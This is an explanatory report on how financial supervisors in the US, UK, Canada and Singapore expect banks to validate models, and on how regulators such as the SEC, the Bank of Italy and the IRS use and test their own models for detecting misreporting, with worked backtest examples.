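Bank supervisors have written guidance specifically about models, covering what a bank should check before and after it starts using one. Audit rules, by contrast, require a firm's technology to be appropriate but leave most of the testing to the firm. US bank guidance on models dates back at least to 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on credit scoring models. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models in general, known as SR 11-7, in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

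Banks depend on models for decisions that can lose a great deal of money, such as whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses. Lending models are relatively easy to validate because a bank that predicts that 3% of its borrowers will default can wait and count the defaults. But if it searches its own records for errors, it may never learn how many it missed, so validation methods that work well for lending models need some adapting for detection models.

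On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance also replaces a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law. It has no separate section on money laundering or fraud, so models that detect them now come under its general principles.

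### Which tools the US guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition is the same whether the bank uses the model for lending, fraud or reporting. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance covers other AI models.

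The table applies this definition to some invented tools at a large US bank.

| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that checks whether the totals in a return add up | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Filter that flags journals posted at weekends | No | Fixed rule with no statistical theory |
| Isolation forest that ranks journals for internal audit | Probably | Statistical method that produces a score |
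| Neural network that scores card payments for fraud | Yes | AI model that is neither generative nor agentic |
| Language model that looks for odd figures in a return | No | Generative AI |

The agencies do not define "complex", so banks could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. The guidance is also hard to apply to tools that combine a model with fixed rules, such as XYZ LLP's tool in the FRC's example, which adds the results of the rules to the model's score. If a bank built a similar tool, only the model would clearly fall under the guidance, but a validator who ignored the rules would learn little about which journals the bank ends up checking.

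The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to have controls for a language model or any other tool outside the guidance, and to use its own risk management to decide which controls are suitable. In April, the agencies were also planning to issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation work. If an internal audit team has its own anomaly detector, the team is subject to the same process it reviews, so somebody outside the team should probably validate the detector.

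### Size and legal force

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least annually, but the new guidance sets no fixed interval.

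The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank also has to file accurate returns whether or not it uses a model to check them, and a thorough validation report would not excuse a wrong figure.

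### The components of validation

Validation has three components under the guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, along with the developer's tests. A neural network may have little theory to examine. The agencies accept that for some models other evidence may be more practical, such as measures of how the inputs affect the output or a comparison with another model.

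Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. The agencies do not require backtesting, which is one form of outcomes analysis, for every model, because the right approach depends on the model's purpose and method and on the available data. Developers may also test the model on data they kept out of training (out-of-sample tests) and on data from a different period (out-of-time tests). For a detector, data from a later period usually make the more realistic test, because the business may have changed since the training period.

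Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers, data or markets change. The bank sets its own performance thresholds. If results keep falling outside them, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

Validation generally happens before a bank first uses a model. In an urgent case the bank might use a model before validating it, but it should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

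The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing for the bank to act on what they find. The agencies say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. A bank can therefore use reviewers from another business team, but a developer's close colleague would struggle to show independence.

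More important models warrant more work. Importance, which the agencies call materiality, depends on a model's purpose and how much its output affects the bank's decisions. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than other models.

### Validating a model that checks regulatory returns

Suppose a US bank with $80 billion in assets files a quarterly return containing 2,000 figures. Its existing software checks only that the totals add up. The bank builds a statistical model that predicts each figure from earlier quarters and from related figures. The model lists the 100 figures furthest from their predictions, and staff check those before filing. The numbers in this example are invented.

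The model helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement, which makes it fairly important. The damage it could do depends on how staff use it. An error that the model misses leaves the bank no worse off than before if staff keep all their old checks, but it ends up in the return if they stop checking the other 1,900 figures.

A validator would first ask where the model gets its data. If the model and the return both draw on a database that has always omitted one subsidiary's loans, the figures will be consistent and the model will not flag the omission. The agencies raise a similar concern about groups of models that rely on the same data.

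The bank can backtest the model on labelled errors, which auditors searching for fraud usually lack. When the bank discovers a mistake after filing, it corrects the return, so its archive should contain both the wrong figure and the right one. The developers train the model on returns from 2014 to 2021, and the validator tests it on the 16 returns from 2022 to 2025. The test has to use the figures the bank first filed, because if the bank's database has overwritten the wrong figures with the corrections, there are no errors for the model to find.

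Those 16 returns contain 32,000 figures, of which the bank later corrected 80. The model's lists include 52 of the 80, a recall of 65%. They also include 1,548 figures with no known error, so precision is about 3%. That may be acceptable, since staff have only 100 figures to check each quarter.

Recall depends on whether the validator counts wrong figures or the mistakes that caused them. Sixty of the wrong figures were separate slips, such as a missing digit, and the model caught 50 of them. The other 20 came from two faulty formulas, each of which produced one wrong figure a quarter for ten quarters. The model flagged the first wrong figure from each formula, then treated the new level as normal and missed the other 18. Fixing the formulas when the model first flagged them would have prevented those 18 errors. Recall is 52 out of 80, or 65%, if the validator counts wrong figures, and 52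 out of 62, or 84%, if it counts mistakes. Both percentages are correct, so a bank that reports only one should explain what it counted.

The validator would also compare the model with something much simpler. Suppose a list of the 100 figures that changed most since the previous quarter finds 45 of the 62 mistakes. The model finds 15 mistakes that this list misses, but misses 8 that the list finds. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the bank doesn't yet have strong evidence that its model is better. Using both lists might be worthwhile, since together they find 60 of the 62 mistakes, though staff could have up to twice as many figures to check.

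These 62 are only the mistakes that somebody discovered. The bank could add errors that staff corrected before filing, if it kept the drafts. It could also plant kinds of error that are missing from its records, such as a figure that has been slightly too low in every return since 2014. The model would probably miss this because the figure never changes suddenly.

After launch, the bank buys a smaller lender. Nearly every figure in the next return jumps, and legitimate changes push real errors out of the top 100 on the list. The model's software has not changed, but under the US guidance a change in the bank's activities is itself a reason to check whether the model still works. The bank might adjust the predictions to allow for the acquisition, or do more manual checks until it has a few quarters of combined data.

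Finally, suppose the validator recommends that staff keep checking the largest figures by hand, whatever the model's scores. The head of regulatory reporting disagrees because the bank bought extra computing power expecting to save staff time. If the head of reporting can simply overrule the recommendation, the validator's review does not count as effective challenge.

A validator would want evidence on each part of the guidance. The items in this table show how a bank might apply the guidance to the returns model, but the guidance does not prescribe them.

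| Part of the guidance | Evidence for the returns model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and materiality | A statement of which figures the model covers and which manual checks it replaces |
| Conceptual soundness | Reasons for choosing the method; a list of data sources, including any that the return also uses; explanations of a sample of flags |
| Outcomes analysis | A backtest on later returns as first filed; recall by type and size of error; a comparison with a simpler method; results for planted errors |
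| Ongoing monitoring | The number of flags each quarter that were real errors; the scores of errors that somebody else found; thresholds for reviewing the model |
| Effective challenge | The validator's qualifications and reporting line; recommendations and what the bank did about them |
| Governance and documentation | An entry in the bank's list of models; a named owner; limitations; a record of versions and changes |

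### Models from outside suppliers

The principles still apply when a bank buys a detector, even if it doesn't receive the code, training data or methodology. The Federal Reserve calls it sound practice to understand a supplier's model, including its design, development data and performance. Either the bank or an outside party can validate the model. The bank should also keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes, and should document, justify and evaluate any customisation.

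A bank that followed the US guidance would therefore also compare the model's output with errors in its own returns, even after an outside review like those of MindBridge's algorithms. The bank can do this without seeing the code.

Doing this with a supplier's model can give misleading results. US banks' quarterly Call Reports are public, so the supplier may have trained the model on the corrected versions of the same returns the bank uses as a test. The model could then do well because its training data included the right answers. The bank should ask when the training data end and test the model only on later returns. If the supplier won't say, the bank could start collecting results from the day it installs the model, though it would take years to build up as many errors as in the example.

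### The UK's SS1/23

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *SS1/23*, its supervisory statement on model risk, in May 2023. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover how a bank identifies and classifies models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage they can do.

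SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. A digital bank that uses standard formulas for its capital could therefore run dozens of fraud models and be outside SS1/23. In *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft, the Prudential Regulation Authority explains that it changed the scope before finalising the policy.

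For a bank within scope, the expectations seem to reach well beyond capital models. A June 2024 article published by UK Finance, the banking trade body, reports that technical officers at the Bank of England confirmed this broader reading to its writer. On that reading, the expectations would cover a tool for detecting errors in returns if the bank using it has an approved capital model. The article gives its writer's own opinion and is weaker evidence than a statement from the PRA.

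The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) amended SS1/23 in April 2026. In *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), the PRA says that the expectations "are not conditions for internal model approval" and gives firms 12 months to comply after they first receive permission for a capital model. So a poorly validated returns detector would not, by itself, prevent a bank from getting that permission, but the PRA could still criticise how the bank manages its models.

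### Canada's E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has a broader guideline than the US guidance. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, dated 11 September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The previous version, from 2017, was for deposit-taking institutions. The new definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline applies to every type of model and prohibits none. A Canadian bank that used a language model to check its returns would therefore have to consider it under E-23, whereas the US guidance would not cover a US bank's language model.

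E-23 separates the people who review a model from those who approve it. A reviewer examines its concept, inputs, assumptions and performance. An approver, often a senior committee, then decides whether the institution may use it. This approval is internal, like an audit firm's certification of a tool, and OSFI does not approve the model.

Each model gets a risk rating, which determines how much review, documentation and monitoring it needs and who can approve it. An institution can exempt a model with negligible risk from the full requirements, but it needs a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions. The returns detector's rating could depend on how important the return is, how complex the model is, how reliable its data are and how much it does without human involvement.

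OSFI is also more specific than the US agencies about data. The data used to develop a model should be accurate, representative, timely and traceable to their source. An institution deciding to use AI should consider how explainable the model needs to be and whether an opaque model needs other controls. Traceability would be particularly valuable for the returns detector, because the validator could tell whether the bank originally filed an old figure or corrected it later.

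### Singapore's AI guidelines

On 7 October 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its newest guidelines, which deal specifically with AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. They presumably do not cover a rule-based filter that does not use AI, however important it is.

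Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027, and those in sections 5 and 6, on controls over the AI life cycle, by 7 October 2028. Since testing is part of that life cycle, a bank in Singapore probably has until the 2028 date to meet the expectations most relevant to validating a detector. MAS's earlier review of AI at banks, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), already had a section on validation.

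ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms in Asia, argued that the draft was too broad and could require "full AI governance for low-impact internal tools", giving anomaly detection as an example. MAS kept the wide scope, but Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists risk-proportionate application among the key expectations. ASIFMA's objection is reasonable for a detector that only adds to existing checks, but a detector that lets staff stop checking thousands of figures is not low-impact, even though it is internal.

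The November 2025 draft similarly tied explainability to risk. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, relevant considerations are how far the institution relies on AI for the final decision and how much the AI affects customers or risk management. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether institutions need more guidance on agentic AI.

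The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Country | Institutions covered | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Excluded | Issued 17 April 2026; not enforceable |
| United Kingdom | Firms with permission to use internal capital models | No express exclusion | In effect since 17 May 2024; amended April 2026 |
| Canada | All federally regulated financial institutions | Covered if it meets the broad definition of a model | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
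| Singapore | All financial institutions | Covered | Takes effect in phases, October 2027 and October 2028 |

### Capital models and the bunq ruling

European supervisors formally approve some models, but these calculate capital requirements rather than detect misreporting. The ECB's guide to internal models (2025) cites the EU law that requires the ECB to permit a bank's credit, counterparty and market risk models if the bank meets the legal requirements. The July 2025 edition has a new section on machine learning. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), machine learning models should be adequately explainable and their performance should justify their complexity. A bank that wants to replace a simple regression with a neural network would therefore need to show that the network's better predictions justify its added complexity. Management Solutions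 (2025), a consultancy, adds that the ECB expects a validation function independent of the developers, periodic reviews and structured records of validation decisions.

A Dutch case about the online bank bunq concerned money-laundering checks, not misreporting. bunq used data, including customers' transactions, to establish why people wanted an account, instead of asking each of them a standard set of questions. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, considered this a breach of the law. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the final court for such disputes, largely sided with bunq on this point. The law required a result but let banks choose their method, so the central bank had to prove that bunq's method did not achieve that result, and it had not. The tribunal upheld criticism of other checks, including some on the source of politically exposed customers' money.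 It did not rule on the accuracy of bunq's software, and a bank in a similar dispute would still be safer with its own test results.

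## Models regulators use to find misreporting

Regulators also run detection models themselves on the accounts and returns that companies and banks send them. This is the clearest form of acceptance, but it shows only that regulators accept the models for their own purpose, which is usually to choose what to examine first.

### The SEC's Accounting Quality Model

The best-known of these models is the SEC's Accounting Quality Model (AQM). While the SEC was still designing it, Lewis (2012), then the agency's chief economist, explained in *Risk Modeling at the SEC* how it would work. The model looks for earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look higher or smoother. Some of this is fraud, but much of it is legal.

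Regulators look for evidence of misreporting in a company's accruals, the difference between its reported profit and its free cash flow. For example, a company with a reported profit of $100 million and free cash flow of $60 million has accruals of $40 million. Many accruals are routine, but others are discretionary, meaning they depend on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

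Traditional models predict a company's routine accruals and treat the rest as discretionary. If a model predicts $25 million for this company, it attributes the other $15 million to managers' judgement. That can be unfair, because the $15 million also includes anything legitimate that the model left out. The AQM adds factors that may explain the discretionary part:

total accruals = effect of routine factors + effect of discretionary factors + unexplained remainder

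Lewis divided the discretionary factors into risk indicators and risk inducers. Indicators are directly associated with earnings management and include high reported profits alongside low taxable income, heavy use of off-balance-sheet deals, changes of auditor and late results. Inducers, such as a falling market share or profits below those of competitors, give managers a motive to manage earnings. The SEC compares each company with others in its industry, so that a practice common to all airlines, for example, does not make every airline look suspicious.

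Lewis said the SEC had not built a model that can "detect fraud", and he acknowledged a perception among academics that standard models often fail to identify earnings management reliably. SEC staff tested the AQM by checking how well it predicted the SEC's past accounting enforcement cases, which is also a common test for academic fraud models. Lewis did not report the AQM's recall or precision.

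Even a good result on that test would be hard to interpret, because the SEC has caught only some of the companies that misreported. A critic quoted in Cooley's *SEC Employs New Tools to Detect Earnings Manipulation and Other Illegal Activity* called reliance on caught cases "inherently skewed". If SEC investigators had always overlooked a certain kind of fraud, a model that found it would appear to raise false alarms.

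### How a flag reaches an investigator

The AQM later became part of a broader tool, Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA). Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's renewed focus on accounting fraud* reports that CIRA had more than 100 measures in early 2015. By October 2016 it had more than 230, according to *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, a talk to accounting academics by Bauguess, then the SEC's deputy chief economist.

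One measure compares a company's inventory growth with its sales growth. If a retailer's stock doubles while its sales stay flat, it may be holding goods it cannot sell for the value recorded in its accounts. Other measures cover auditors, tax and unusually smooth earnings. According to an SEC speech, CIRA organises financial data that companies have already labelled in XBRL, a machine-readable format. This saves staff from copying figures out of thousands of annual reports.

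SEC staff see the measures on a dashboard and decide how to respond. The mildest response is a comment letter, in which the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asks a company about its filing. Lewis told the Journal of Accountancy that an unusual pattern might lead only to such a letter. When the SEC receives a tip about a company, an investigator can also use CIRA to check immediately whether the company's figures are consistent with the allegation.

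A high-risk score alone does not establish fraud. Investigators still have to show that there was a material deception connected with buying or selling securities, and that someone acted with intent or knowledge of wrongdoing. Financial ratios cannot establish what someone knew or intended. Bauguess called analytics "only the first step" and objected to the press nickname for the AQM, "Robocop", because it implied that a machine made the decisions.

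### The earnings-per-share cases

The SEC's earnings-per-share (EPS) initiative has a clearer public record because it has produced enforcement cases. It looks for improper adjustments that help a company meet analysts' EPS forecasts. Law360's *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings* (2021) notes that the SEC never formally announced the initiative and mentioned it only when bringing cases.

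The adjustments can be tiny. Suppose a company with 100 million shares earns $49.4 million, or 49.4 cents a share, which it would report as 49 cents. Analysts expect 50. If someone reduces an expense estimate by $100,000, earnings rise to 49.5 cents, which rounds up to 50. The change is only 0.2% of profit, so an auditor or an anomaly detector that looks for large amounts could easily pass it. It becomes suspicious when the company barely reaches its target quarter after quarter with the help of late manual entries.

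The SEC (2020) announced the first two cases from its Earnings-Per-Share Initiative that September. Interface, a carpet manufacturer, had made unsupported manual adjustments over several quarters in 2015 and 2016, as CFO Dive reported. The case against Fulton Financial, a Pennsylvania bank, concerned an allowance it used in valuing mortgage-related assets. Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions Under Earnings-Per-Share Initiative* (2020) notes that one case involved a single penny per share, which was enough to meet analysts' expectations for one quarter. Interface agreed to pay $5 million and Fulton $1.5 million, and neither company admitted or denied wrongdoing, according to Stempel at Reuters.

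In 2021 the SEC charged a third company, Healthcare Services Group, along with its chief financial officer and its controller. More cases may have followed.

These cases show that the initiative can lead investigators to conduct worth penalising, including conduct too small for most other searches to find. But the SEC has not said how many companies its analysis flagged, so we can't calculate its precision, the share of flags that were correct. Three cases from 10 flagged companies would be an excellent result, while three from 1,000 would mean many fruitless inquiries.

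### The SEC's one published backtest, and its tools in 2026

The only performance figure found for an SEC model of this kind comes from a different area, investment adviser filings. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017) describes a two-stage model. The first stage sorts the filings by topic, measures how negative their language is and identifies unusual ones. The second combines those results with past SEC examination findings to predict which advisers are risky.

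In backtests, the model was five times better than random selection at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. If few filings merit a referral, most flags could still be false alarms. Bauguess acknowledged that innocent behaviour often explains a flag, and said a model's prediction should never be the sole basis for an enforcement action.

We found no source confirming that the SEC still uses the AQM, CIRA or the EPS initiative in 2026. The SEC's web page on its use of AI (SEC, 2024), last reviewed in January 2026, mentions none of them. It describes an AI task force set up in August 2025 and links to an inventory of AI uses for 2025.

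A tool's absence from such an inventory would not prove that the SEC had retired it, because the federal definition of what agencies must list has changed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had to include every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024. Bauguess described CIRA as classical statistical modelling, so the SEC could have kept running a similar tool without listing it as AI.

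### Central banks' searches for errors in bank returns

Central banks can test a model much more easily than the SEC can, because they can ask the bank whether a flagged figure is wrong. Banks usually have no reason to defend a misplaced decimal point, but a company that has manipulated its profits is likely to deny it.

The Bank of Italy used this advantage to test a model on the number of debit cards that banks said they had issued. The data came from half-yearly reports between December 2016 and June 2018. The model, a quantile regression forest, builds many decision trees that group similar past reports, then uses the values in the matching groups to estimate a plausible range for each new figure. If small regional banks like the one reporting normally have between 8,000 and 12,000 cards, a figure of 90,000 falls outside the range and the model flags it. The same figure from a national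 bank might pass. (These card numbers are invented.)

The model found outliers that the central bank's existing checks had missed. Its ranges also reflect each bank's characteristics and update automatically when new reports arrive, so analysts do not have to keep setting limits by hand. When the central bank checked the flagged figures with the banks that reported them, the model's precision was 77%, meaning that about 23 of every 100 flagged figures were correct.

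This is better evidence than the Bank of England published from its MindBridge trials, which included no detection rates. But the central bank asked only about figures the model had flagged, so the model's recall is unknown. The model might also do worse on a more complicated return, since a count of cards is fairly simple to predict.

The result also depends on banks answering carefully. A busy reporting team might confirm a wrong figure without checking the source, and the central bank would then record a correct flag as a false alarm. *Application of classification algorithms for the assessment of confirmation to quality remarks*, another Bank of Italy study, uses algorithms to assess the confirmations that banks send back.

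A second approach is to train a model on past corrections. *Learning from revisions* presents a machine learning process, developed by Cusano, Marinelli and Piermattei, for finding errors in Italian banks' reports on loans to the private sector. The Bank of Italy uses these reports to produce statistics on banks' balance sheets, so a large error could affect published figures on lending. Past revisions provide real examples of errors, but only of errors that somebody noticed.

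Other central-bank research compares different returns that describe the same lending. AnaCredit, a euro-area database, contains details of individual loans, while banks' balance-sheet statistics and supervisory returns contain totals. The totals rarely match exactly, because the reports have different purposes and definitions. Models can learn how the sources normally relate and flag loans or totals that break the pattern for the bank to check. This should catch an error that affects only one report, but not an error in a database that all the reports draw on.

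In 2025, Benedetto, Crestini and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI and machine learning by the Bank of Italy's statistical staff. The central bank clearly wants these methods to support its routine handling of returns, but no confirmation has been found that the debit-card model became a permanent check.

### Outside scrutiny of the US tax authority's models

The most detailed outside reviews of a public body's detection models concern the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS looks for incorrect tax returns, not misstated accounts, but like financial regulators it must choose a few filings from a very large number. Two official watchdogs have examined how it does so.

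The IRS uses AI models to select individual tax returns for a research programme. It audits these returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and uses the results to update other models that select returns for ordinary audits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the research programme's models in *Tax Gap* (2024).

For tax year 2019, the IRS chose 4,000 returns by its traditional method and 4,000 with AI. To pick 1,500 of the AI-selected returns, models sorted taxpayers into groups and the IRS selected at random within each group, so every return had a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large change in tax. The random sample is valuable because it includes returns that the models rate as low-risk, and auditing those can reveal what the models miss.

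The IRS then dropped the traditional method before evaluating the new one. GAO found that draft documents contained options for designing the models but no record of which ones officials had chosen. The finished technical documents included a step for splitting the data before running the models, but no instructions for doing it. The IRS also had not finalised a process for checking the models after an update. Officials explained that they considered the project a pilot, although they had already decided to keep using it.

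The IRS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since tracked its progress.

| Recommendation | Latest published status |
|---|---|
| Analyse the tax errors that human auditors miss | Open; the IRS is developing a new method |
| Record the design options chosen and how the IRS set risk levels | Done |
| Record technical details, such as how to split the data | Done |
| Record how to update the selection process | Done |
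| Record how to assess and validate updated models | Partly done; work on the process was on hold in May 2025 |
| Plan how to evaluate the new selection process | Partly done; one part of the plan is unfinished |

Outside scrutiny improved the records. But the IRS finished documenting how it had built the models before it finished documenting how to validate them, and a bank's validator would probably consider the validation documentation at least as urgent.

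Any model trained on audit results would learn to treat many faulty returns as correct, because auditors miss errors. The IRS estimates underreported individual income tax at $145 billion a year before adjusting for errors that its auditors did not detect, and $278 billion after. If the adjustment is right, the audits detected only about half of the missing tax. The IRS is unsure whether the adjustment is too high or too low, and it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice to find out.

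### What happened after the IRS launched its models

The other watchdog is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Its 2025 report, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, examined models that the IRS had built for ordinary audits.

| What the model does | Test before use | Results by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests three issues to examine on an individual's return | Historical data and a controlled pilot against manual selection | No process for measuring whether it beats the old method |
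| Scores returns of companies with $10 million to $250 million in assets | Backtest on past audits, but no randomised test | No specific data on its audits |
| Scores returns of large partnerships | Test of performance, but no pilot | First 82 audits still open |
| Selects individuals' returns for audit | Pilot | No decision to deploy it |

The IRS did a reasonable amount of testing before launch but very little measurement afterwards, much like the six large UK audit firms in 2024. It could estimate one benefit of the first model, about $26 million a year in extra tax assessments, but that came from moving 14 employees from sorting returns to auditing them, so it was not evidence that the model chose better issues.

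The pilot of the last model shows why a single measure can mislead. The model would have found larger errors in the wrong returns it caught and raised more tax per hour of auditing, but a larger share of its audits would have ended with no change to the tax return. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight the IRS gives to the time and worry of people who had done nothing wrong.

Two of the IRS's practices would suit an audit firm. Staff who review companies' returns do not see the model's scores, which should reduce automation bias. They may still guess that a return reached them because it looked odd. The IRS was also reviewing a sample of large partnerships that its model had rated as having no risk. There were only about 1,600 such partnerships, so a sample could reveal far more than one taken from a ledger with 100,000 journals.

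The IRS agreed to document how it uses audit results to refine its models and how it monitors their performance, but made both promises subject to staffing. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS's research unit had since lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and that the team overseeing AI had lost more than three-quarters of its staff. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because there might be nobody to carry out the audits.

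### Why a lead needs less evidence than an audit conclusion

Suppose a regulator receives 5,000 annual reports, of which 100 contain a serious misstatement, and its staff have time to study 500. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 misstatements, assuming they recognise every one they read. A model five times better than random would lead them to 50. That would be a large improvement, even though 450 of the reports they studied would be sound and they would miss the other 50 misstatements.

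A model can be useful to a regulator even if its recall would be dangerously low for an audit, provided that staff investigate before they accuse anyone. An audit opinion also covers the entries that no tool flagged, but a regulator gives no opinion on the companies it leaves alone.

This argument is weaker if the model replaces another way of choosing filings. If staff would have found 40 misstatements through their own judgement and tips from the public, the model adds only 10. The model might also give low scores to a whole class of company, which would then receive hardly any attention. A regulator can guard against this by choosing some filings at random, as the IRS does in its research programme.

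False flags still do harm, mostly to people outside the regulator. Lewis noted that wrongly tagging a company for earnings management burdens both the company and the staff who investigate it. A wrongly flagged bank has to recheck correct figures, and a taxpayer has to find old receipts and perhaps pay an accountant. TIGTA reported that nearly half of the company audits an older IRS model selected from 2015 to 2018 ended with no change.

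The burden of audits may also fall unfairly on some groups, even if the audits themselves have fair outcomes. GAO has criticised the IRS for not considering unintended bias in the automated system that selects people who claim refundable tax credits for audit. The IRS does not collect data on race or ethnicity, but a model can still treat groups differently if they tend to claim different credits.

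### How much of their own evidence regulators publish

A 2020 executive order first required US agencies to publish an inventory of the AI they use, and Congress later put that requirement into law. The current guidance, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21), calls for minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI. TIGTA cites federal guidance that agencies should keep testing their models in real-world conditions, which the IRS had neglected to do.

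The SEC's *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (2025) mostly describes what the agency intends to do. In September 2025 the SEC still planned to develop a process for documenting and validating the minimum practices for high-impact AI. It also planned to decide case by case which uses were high-impact, and the plan does not settle whether a model used only to suggest which filings to read would qualify. The SEC may have no access to the code or the model for much of its commercial AI, which is the same difficulty an audit firm faces when it buys a detector.

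AI inventories contain little information about detection models. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. GAO also found that more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency, and that the IRS had left out several tools for building criminal cases. In February 2026 the IRS resumed having its own experts review high-impact uses, which could produce better evidence, though the IRS may not publish it.

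Regulators therefore publish less validation evidence than a well-run bank would keep on file under the US guidance on models. The Bank of Italy's 77% figure is a partial exception. The comparison is not entirely fair, because banks and audit firms don't have to publish their validation files either, but show them to supervisors and inspectors. GAO and TIGTA review the IRS's tools in a similar way, but no published outside review of the SEC's tools for screening company accounts has been found.

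Regulators have good reason to keep some details of their models secret, because a company that knew which ratios raised its score could adjust its accounts to lower it. TIGTA's public report blacks out many details of the IRS's models. That reason hardly applies to overall results. If the SEC published how many companies the EPS initiative had flagged and how many of those flags led to a case, outsiders could judge the initiative's precision without learning how to evade detection.

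## What backtests of misstatement-detection models show

Academic researchers have published far more about how well their fraud models work than regulators, audit firms or vendors have. Most of this research tests models that use the figures in a company's annual report to estimate how likely it is that the company misstated them. Researchers backtest these models on old reports because they now know which companies the authorities caught. A regulator could ask a vendor for a similar backtest, but would have to check it closely, because the main finding of one prominent study did not hold up after a check of its data.

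### How a company-level backtest works

A backtest needs labels recording whether each company's accounts were wrong in each year. For US companies, researchers often use the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), which describe accounting misconduct that the SEC has acted against. They can also use restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts, but many restatements fix honest mistakes.

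The researcher trains the model on earlier years and tests it on later ones. A random split of the reports could let the model learn from frauds in 2005 and then "predict" frauds in 2003, using information that no investigator had at the time.

A backtest should also leave a gap between the training years and the test year, because fraud takes time to discover. Suppose an investigator in early 2005 wants to screen companies' reports for 2004. The SEC has not yet acted on most frauds from 2002 and 2003, so a model trained on those years with today's labels would use information the investigator lacked. With a four-year gap, the researcher trains the model on reports through 2000, skips 2001 to 2003 and tests it on 2004. The researcher then moves everything forward a year and repeats the test.

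Leakage occurs when information from the test gets into the training data, and it makes a model look better in a backtest than it would be in use.

### A model built on raw accounting figures

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) tried to outperform the models that accounting researchers already used. Their released dataset covers 1991 to 2014 and contains 146,045 company-years, each of which is one company's accounts for one year. Of these, 964 (about 0.7%) involved known fraud, drawn from 413 AAERs. The main test covered 2003 to 2008.

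The usual benchmark was the F-score from Dechow and colleagues (2011). It uses a logistic regression, which multiplies each of seven variables by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The variables include growth in unpaid customer bills and inventory, and whether the company has recently issued shares or debt. Bao and colleagues compared their model with a similar regression that used 14 financial ratios.

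Bao and colleagues' model used 28 raw figures, such as sales, inventory, total debt and the share price, rather than ratios. Accounting experts choose ratios that a theory links to fraud, and Bao and colleagues reasoned that this might leave out useful information if the theories are incomplete.

The model uses a method called RUSBoost. Boosting builds a series of decision trees, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their predictions. Because only about one in 150 company-years involves fraud, a tree could be highly accurate just by labeling every case honest. RUSBoost therefore discards most of the honest cases at random before it builds each tree.

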